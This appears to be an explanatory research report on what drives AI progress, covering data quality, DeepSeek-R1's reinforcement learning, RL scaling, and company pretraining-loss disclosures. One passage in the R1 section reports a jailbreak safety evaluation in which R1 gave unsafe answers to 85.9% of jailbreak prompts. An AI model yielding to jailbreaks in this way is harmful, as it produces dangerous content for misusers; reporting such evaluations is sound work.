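Repetition is unlikely to explain Patel and Han's 12.0x. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 10^19 FLOP run would use about 6 billion tokens, less than one pass through OpenWebText. The choice of benchmark could explain some of the gap. Gundlach points out that FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag, and a classifier that selects text for its effect on test scores could favor text that resembles the tests. He finds the data thesis more convincing for specialized benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

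A sister contest, nanochat's *Leaderboard*, lets contestants change the training data. It records the time needed to match the largest GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 evaluations. Andrej Karpathy, who runs it, tried several other datasets without success before switching to NVIDIA's ClimbMix in March 2026. According to the record table, that switch cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a speedup of 1.37x. It was one of four improvements that cut the time from 3.04 hours to 1.80 in about six weeks, and it accounted for 60% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Karpathy also went back to a slightly smaller model in the same record, so the new data may not account for quite all of that record's gain.

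The benchmark was noisy. Karpathy's seven runs of the ClimbMix recipe scored between 0.251 and 0.268. Three fell below the target of 0.2565, although the average was above it. A single run could easily have made the better data look like a failure, which is a reason to distrust small differences within Patel and Han's grid, which had only one run per configuration.

### From small models to large ones

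Meta trained the largest Llama 3 with almost 4 million times the compute of Patel and Han's biggest runs. Some small-scale gains remain after a modest increase in size. Jordan scaled an October 2024 version of the speedrun recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's earlier reproduction of GPT-2. That cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, while the small version at the time was about 3.5 times as fast as its own baseline. Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network.

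Tests like these would miss a change whose value grows with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's does. Gundlach sees no speedrun improvement that clearly behaves this way. In image recognition, Bello and colleagues found that widening a ResNet worked best in runs of 10 passes through the data, but deepening it was clearly better in runs of 350, so a short trial would have pointed to the wrong design for long runs.

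Patel and Han argue that much model research made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting bigger networks into memory, and that saving compute was never the main value of most of it. An experiment with small models doesn't measure that benefit. Filtering may also matter less as models grow, because larger networks have more capacity to spare for poor text and strict filtering leaves too little text for a long run. For both reasons, the experiment would overstate data's share of progress at the frontier.

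However, the 12.0x figure greatly understates the disadvantage of having only the 2019 text at the scale of Llama 3's largest model. Training on as many tokens as that model did would take more than 1,700 passes through OpenWebText. Newer collections are better partly because they are bigger, and that advantage barely shows in a run that needs 6 billion tokens.

Filtering also has a limit, since most of the collections in the study were selected from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Text written by other models could extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test it. They list its value as one of the main open questions about whether gains from data can continue.

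## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on an unchanged network

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained R1 and several related models from the same pretrained weights and published their scores. They all have the same architecture, so any difference between them comes from post-training.

### From V3-Base to R1-Zero

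DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts Transformer that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek pretrained the base on 14.8 trillion tokens. The chat model learned partly from an early R1 during post-training, but the base did not, because DeepSeek added no synthetic data to the web pages and e-books it used for pretraining. The pretraining data still included plenty of worked mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

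The other branch began with R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe skipping instruction tuning and applying RL directly to V3-Base. They suspected that human examples would confine the model to human ways of solving problems. In the prompt, they asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer, each in its own tags.

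### How GRPO works

The RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a model's answers to the same question with one another. Each step of R1-Zero's training went as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r. It compares a mathematical result with the known solution, or runs code against test cases. Correct use of the tags earns a separate reward.
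3. The program turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / std, using the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards for that question.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. Ignoring the reward for tags, each correct answer receives 1 and each wrong answer receives 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces each correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer.

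If all 16 answers to a question fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that question, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. GRPO therefore depends on a base model that sometimes succeeds.

The full update maximizes the average, over all the answers to a question, of

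min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D_KL,

where ρ is the new model's probability of giving that answer divided by the old model's. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a set range in one update. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

An older algorithm, PPO, estimates advantages with a second network about as large as the model itself. GRPO doesn't need that network, which saves memory. DeepSeek also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo. But text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the team struggled to train a value model good enough to guide the search.

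### What changed in the scores

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Human competitors average about 38%. The table compares four models that share V3-Base's architecture and pretraining. A dash means DeepSeek gives no score for the base model on that test.

| Test | V3-Base | V3 (chat) | R1-Zero | R1 |
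|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | – | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | – | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 20.1 | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

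The largest gains came in mathematics and programming contests, where a program can check the answers. Performance on software repair improved much less, and DeepSeek explains that it did little RL on those tasks because each evaluation takes a long time. R1-Zero followed instructions less well than its base model and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer.

DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults. It first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning, and the resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME. A round of RL raised the score to 74.0%, and fine-tuning on about 800,000 further examples, many of them the model's own best answers, raised it to 78.1%. A final round of RL added less than two points in mathematics but raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general writing and helpfulness, from 62.1 to 87.6.

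Leaked test questions explain little of this. R1 solved 75% of the AIME 2025 problems, which appeared after DeepSeek had collected the pretraining data.

Post-training also changed how the models responded to misuse. DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Without an external filter, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%. A reviewer who relied on V3's results because the two models share a base and an architecture would have missed the difference.

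### How the answers grew

R1-Zero's answers became steadily longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "mistake", "however" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as the model reviewed its own work more often. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped.

Guo and colleagues highlight an "aha moment" in which the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Their chart shows the surge after about step 8,000, close to when they raised the limit on response length, so the higher limit may partly explain it.

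The finished R1 generated an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of mathematics contests from 2024. It used fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

### The compute behind R1

V3-Base uses 37 billion weights per token, so the usual approximation puts its pretraining at 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives about 2.66 million GPU hours for that stage. For R1, the supplement to the *Nature* paper lists these costs on the same type of chip:

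| Stage | GPU hours | Share of pretraining hours |
|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | 5.5% |

At a rental price of $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000. It leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

R1-Zero's share is even smaller when measured in FLOP. Its training produced 10,400 × 512, or 5.3 million, answers. If the answers averaged 8,000 tokens, and each token took about 2 FLOP per active weight to generate and 6 to train on, the run used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.4% of pretraining FLOP, about a tenth of the run's share in GPU hours. The average length is an assumption, but we should expect a gap like this because generating answers token by token leaves much of a GPU idle. Under a rule that adds up training FLOP, the step from V3-Base to R1-Zero would barely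 change the total.

### Did RL add abilities or bring them out?

RL might have taught the network new ways to solve problems, or it might have made the network do reliably what V3-Base could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 2% chance per attempt becomes 99% over 256 attempts.

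Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RL. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for one 7-billion-weight model as it went through RL on competition mathematics.

| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
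|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In another comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of them, so lucky guesses do not explain its results. Fine-tuning on R1's answers, by contrast, raised a small model's scores at every number of attempts. They conclude that learning from a stronger model adds new reasoning, while current RL makes existing reasoning more reliable.

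R1-Zero's SimpleQA score, which rose from 20.1 to 30.3, supports the same conclusion. Training on mathematics, code and science problems could hardly have taught it thousands of obscure facts, so it probably became better at retrieving what V3-Base had already stored. Differences in prompting could account for some of the rise.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains the crossover mathematically. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is RL on answers that a program can check.) Suppose one strategy always solves 60 of 100 problems, another always solves the remaining 40, and the base model picks between them at random. The base model solves an average of 50 problems with one attempt per problem and 75 with two. If RL makes the model choose the more successful strategy 90% of the time, it solves an average of 58 with one attempt but only 67 with two. Liu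 proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in average accuracy must make other problems harder for the model. But the proof assumes that RL changes only how often a model uses each strategy, so it doesn't rule out RL improving a strategy or creating one.

Later experiments found exceptions. The ProRL project reported in 2025 that longer training can increase the range of problems a model solves. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, usually found the same decline in mathematics as Yue and colleagues. But on BoxNet, a task their base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% with 1,024. In a comparison of answers to 240 questions, the trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's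 16 attempts.

Neither result proves that RL created a new method. If the base model uses a method in 5% of attempts, there is a 44% chance that the method won't appear in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues themselves show that reweighting is enough to raise pass@1,024. A method that works once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving a problem within 1,024 attempts. If RL makes the method ten times as common, that chance rises to 64%.

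The total number of problems a model solves can fall even as it learns to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems and finds that training made some solvable that had previously failed in all 256 attempts, while others were no longer solved. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's score, while further training on easier ones could lower it. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come partly from training on problems the model could already solve.

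The two sides are hardest to separate on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes each step more reliable, and that these small improvements compound. If a solution has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but testers would have been unlikely to see it complete the solution.

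Some evidence still favours the narrower view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL changed the models' outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. Cai and colleagues found that RL alone lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points. They raised it above the base model's by an average of 9.8 points when they added a few worked solutions from a stronger model before each round of RL.

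No one in this dispute has compared R1-Zero with V3-Base over many attempts. Yue and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion weights, and the run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Size seems to matter, since DeepSeek's early RL runs on a 7-billion-weight and a 16-billion-weight model brought no meaningful gain on AIME. The most likely explanation is that RL mainly strengthened reasoning that V3-Base could already produce, which let the model solve some long problems for the first time.

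Even when RL only makes an existing ability more reliable, the change matters in practice. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a user has to recognize the one correct answer among 1,000. After RL, one or two attempts may be enough. Evaluators who can check answers automatically can look for such an ability before any further training by sampling the base model many times.

### How much comes from longer answers?

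In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer answers. In his example, RL improved performance modestly at a fixed answer length, and much more by letting the model make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. If he is right, much of the gain comes from inference compute, which the developer pays for every time someone uses the model.

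Ord also compares two charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

While training *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights, its developers raised the limit on answers from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Within 500 steps, the average answer grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens, and AIME accuracy rose from 55% to 62%. Ord's figure for inference works out to 30 points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in tokens, so a 1.6-fold increase should add about 6 points, close to the 7 observed. Answer length and accuracy both levelled off afterwards.

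An earlier stage of the same run is evidence that training improves accuracy apart from its effect on answer length. Under the 8,000-token limit, the model first lost accuracy because it had to shorten its reasoning, then recovered over 1,000 to 2,000 steps with the limit unchanged. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is also hard to explain by length alone. By Ord's figure, that would require answers more than 100 times as long, but DeepSeek describes growth from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

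Extra tokens do little for a model that has not learned to use them. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% of the 2024 contest problems using 711 tokens per problem, while R1 solved 61.8%. When DeepSeek had GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and took the most common answer, GPT-4o used more tokens than R1 but its score barely improved. The two models have different bases, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, but it suggests that RL and inference compute help much more together than separately.

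### Have the returns to RL held?

Ord estimates that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they started with so little. OpenAI's charts for o1 and its successor o3 show AIME accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. That is roughly 15 points for each tenfold increase, so each gain of that size required ten times as much RL compute as the one before.

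That added little to total training compute while RL was a small share of it. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's RL used about as much compute as its pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more affordable increase of this size.

RL is also limited by how little information its rewards provide. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord calculates that late in pretraining a model gets about 3 bits of information from each token. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole answer, which may run to 10,000 tokens or more. Ord suspects that RL will therefore produce deep but narrow skills. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this. In their experiments, RL on mathematics always improved mathematics but helped or harmed other subjects depending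 on the model.

Controlled studies agree that returns eventually flatten. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits performance R to an S-shaped curve,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is RL compute, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. The model has made half of its possible gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steeply it improves. With B equal to 1, it takes 9 times C_mid to make 90% of the gain and 99 times to make 99%. A better training method can raise the ceiling or reach it with less compute.

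Better pretraining can change the curve too. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the reward until performance neared its ceiling, and that amount could be predicted from the model's pretraining. For the smallest model, with 20 million weights, pretraining loss also predicted the ceiling. Ord forecasts what more RL would add to a given base model, so his forecast may be too pessimistic if base models keep improving.

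Developers of the largest models rarely disclose how much compute they use for RL, so the forecast is hard to check. Their models improved quickly in 2026, but pretraining also improved that year, and benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of the gain came from RL and how much from pretraining.

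## Pretraining loss and capability at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022 to 2026

DeepSeek published scores for several models that it trained from the same pretrained weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have not done that, but in late 2026 each published the pretraining loss of its main models over several years. Comparing these losses with capability scores roughly shows how much a company's models improved after pretraining, even when the company discloses little else about its training.

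### What the two companies measured

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes a base model as a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. He argues that how fast compressors improve is key to understanding AI progress, and wants companies to use this rate in shared safety standards.

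*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how log-perplexity is calculated. For each token in the test text, the evaluator looks up the probability p that the base model assigned to it based on the preceding text. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all the tokens. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22)/3, or 0.77. GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of about 0.99 is what a model would get if it gave every correct token a probability of 37%. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, the equivalent probability is 47%.

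OpenAI has tracked this number privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For GPT-3.5 and later models, the test text is code from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. Private code is a good choice because a base model cannot have memorized it from the web.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on December 4. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) gives Anthropic's losses and discusses what they leave out. The table combines OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's, which come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

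| Company | Model | Date | Loss on the company's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
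| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves are comparable. Anthropic's numbers are about a third of OpenAI's, but this does not mean its models predict better. Like OpenAI, Anthropic tests on its own codebase, and some code is easier to predict than other code. The companies also use different units. For the same predictions, a loss of 0.90 per token is 0.225 per character if the average token has four characters.

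### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because models with nearly the same loss can have very different abilities. The next table gives his examples, with scores on Anthropic's internal AECI and Epoch AI's public ECI. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the usual name for the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
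| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

The public scores matter because Anthropic calculated AECI itself and had an interest in the argument. The two indexes agree to within two points for all seven models. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4) and o3 (145.3 to 148.5) do not overlap, so o3 was the more capable model despite its higher loss.

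OpenAI's o1 came out seven months after GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher on AECI with the same pretraining loss. The best models before o1 had improved by about 6 points a year, and at that pace the gain would have taken more than two and a half years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

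Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of what better pretraining could do. Both answer without long reasoning, but GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and it scored 10 points higher on AECI. If every additional 10 points required another 0.028 reduction in loss, OpenAI would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 by pretraining alone. None of its models came close to that in 2025. The estimate gives some indication of how much RL and long reasoning contributed, but two models are too few to establish how loss relates to AECI scores, and their post-training also differed.

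The scores do not show how much of the gain is in the weights, because a reasoning model also writes many more tokens before it answers. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's observation that this reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity. Loss therefore does not measure the benefit of either RL or inference compute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, longer answers probably accounted for about half of the gain.

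Equal loss also does not prove that two models share a base. Two networks with different designs and training data could both reach 0.904 on the same code and still contain different information about medicine or law. GPT-4o and o1 probably share a base, which fits their identical losses. The 0.002 difference for o3 is consistent with Epoch AI's suspicion that it came from another base, but is too small to settle the question. DeepSeek's documented case shows a gain in the same direction as OpenAI's but smaller, from 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3 to 139.7 for R1 on the public index.

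The gap is wider over longer periods. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The two models' public ECI scores are 126.2 and 153.3. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, released 14 months apart, also have similar losses, but their scores differ by 21 points. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

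That conclusion is the best evidence here on how much progress came from architecture and how much from training. A redesign that made OpenAI's base models much better at prediction would have lowered the loss, and until 2026 the loss hardly moved. A redesign could still have helped in ways that don't show up in the loss, for instance by reducing the compute needed for long reasoning. Using less compute per token also leaves more for RL.

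Kaplan says that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum abilities but not its maximum. Even the minimum is reliable only if the loss is measured honestly. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, a developer can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

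### Nineteen open-weight models

Ivanov's main contribution, published in November 2026, is to measure the gap between loss and capability across 19 reasoning models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and measure its loss on any text, so Ivanov did not have to rely on companies' own tests. The sample contains every reasoning model with a public ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the machine. The models have 8 billion to 1 trillion weights and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

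Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all of it newer than any of the models' training data, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit

ECI = a + b · L + c · t,

where L is the loss of the base model, t is the release date of the finished model, and a, b and c are constants. The coefficient c shows how much ECI rises per year among models whose bases predict text equally well.

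At fixed loss, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0, and the equation explained 90% of the variation in scores. Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. The gain at fixed loss was therefore about half of the frontier's pace (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%), and the other half was associated with better base models. Architecture, data and scale all contribute to that other half, so the share of progress that came from architecture through lower loss should be well under 50%.

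Simple changes to the method had little effect on the estimate. Restricting the sample to one company's models moved it more, but 52% stayed within the error bars each time. The choice of text also made little difference, which answers an objection Toby Ord raised to OpenAI's record. He argued that newer models train on more code, so a test made of code exaggerates their progress. Among open-weight models, losses on code, web text and other writing rise and fall together closely enough that the exaggeration would be small, though OpenAI's private codebase could be an exception.

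The date is the weak point because, as in Ho and colleagues' fit, its estimated effect includes everything the other terms leave out. Here that includes better RL, longer reasoning, training on the answers of stronger models and closer optimization for benchmarks. Loss also falls over time, so if it is measured with noise, the fit will attribute some of loss's effect to the date, and 6.9 will be too high.

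The share also depends on which trend is used as the denominator. Epoch AI's trend for the whole frontier is 16.6 points a year by the same method, and 6.9 points a year is only 42% of that. Ivanov also doubts whether the result would apply to closed models, especially if companies stopped improving their base models and put all their effort into post-training.

Ivanov's figure of 6.9 covers only part of the effect of post-training. All 19 models in the sample already reason at length, so the figure leaves out the step from an ordinary chat model to a reasoning model and describes only the slower improvement that followed. The change from GPT-4o to o3 includes that step, and it brought a gain of 22 AECI points in 11 months at nearly equal loss.

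### When capability sped up

The overall trend steepened after reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and by 14 points a year afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) ran a more careful test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To avoid rewarding curves that only fit old data well, it fitted each curve to the earlier results and scored it mainly on how well it predicted the next six months.

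Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time), and an index built from mathematics tests. Overall, the data were best fit by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the data do not rule out a more gradual change.

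WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their RL on such settings. All three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. One would expect this pattern if RL caused the acceleration, but WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably. Epoch AI also notes that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute arrived within a few months of each other, so the timing does not show how much each contributed.

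In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist looks at the companies separately and argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast, overtook the others and became the frontier. Anthropic's pace of improvement rose by a similar factor only in late 2025. Its models then caught up because they had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's to begin with.

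Epoch AI's scores support this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025), and by about 23 points a year from Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). These rates are rough, since each comes from only two models, but they suggest that Anthropic's rate doubled once, about a year after OpenAI's did.

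Many observers attribute the more recent speedup to AI agents helping with research, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when agents still performed poorly. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, large-scale RL on reasoning could explain both speedups, with Anthropic adopting it later.

Anthropic's pretraining loss, however, fell from 0.279 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 with Mythos Preview, so its base models also improved during the period when its scores began rising faster. OpenAI's base models had not improved in 2024. Better base models are therefore a possible explanation for the speedup at Anthropic but not at OpenAI, though RL may still be the main cause at Anthropic.

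The size of the speedup is also uncertain because it depends on where one places the break. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's own estimates. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, its models' rate of improvement on the internal index rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. With a break at Opus 4.6, the next major release, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. The 67.4 figure covers only the two months up to Mythos Preview, so a single strong model largely determines it.

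### The break in OpenAI's loss in 2026

OpenAI's pretraining loss declined slowly for years, then began to fall fast in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits the record with two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The fit covers only released models, so it leaves out the unreleased one at 0.732. The ratio is imprecise because there are so few models after the break, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as 4 to 10 times.

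OpenAI's loss fell faster in the first half of 2026, but its capability scores kept to their trend. Its best standard model scored 153.3 on the public index in December 2025 (GPT-5.2) and 161.1 in July 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol), a rate of 13.5 points a year, which is almost exactly the trend since 2024. In 2024, OpenAI's scores had started rising faster while its loss stayed flat.

One explanation for the second mismatch is that a better base needs new post-training before its advantages show, and OpenAI may have been slow to exploit the new bases. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra reached 166, four points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes another explanation, which METR researchers proposed on December 5. They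 suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of a single token, whereas a benchmark scores an answer that may follow thousands of tokens, so the two need not improve together. METR presents this as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

#### Delayed research and larger runs

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous forum writer gw, gives the simplest explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The base model for GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later. That was enough time for a very large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. On this account, OpenAI fixed its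 pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used the extra compute it had accumulated. gw does not insist this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

Scale could plausibly account for much of the fall. Under the 2020 scaling law, in which ten times the compute lowers loss by 11%, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 30 times as much compute, a large but not absurd increase for two and a half years. The law describes web text and assumes no minimum loss, so the true factor for code could be much higher.

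Anthropic's record is a useful check because it lacks OpenAI's long plateau. We can express each fall as a percentage of the loss to avoid the problem of units.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (break in February 2026) | about 2% a year | about 19% a year |
| Anthropic (before and after April 2026) | about 7% a year | about 18% a year |

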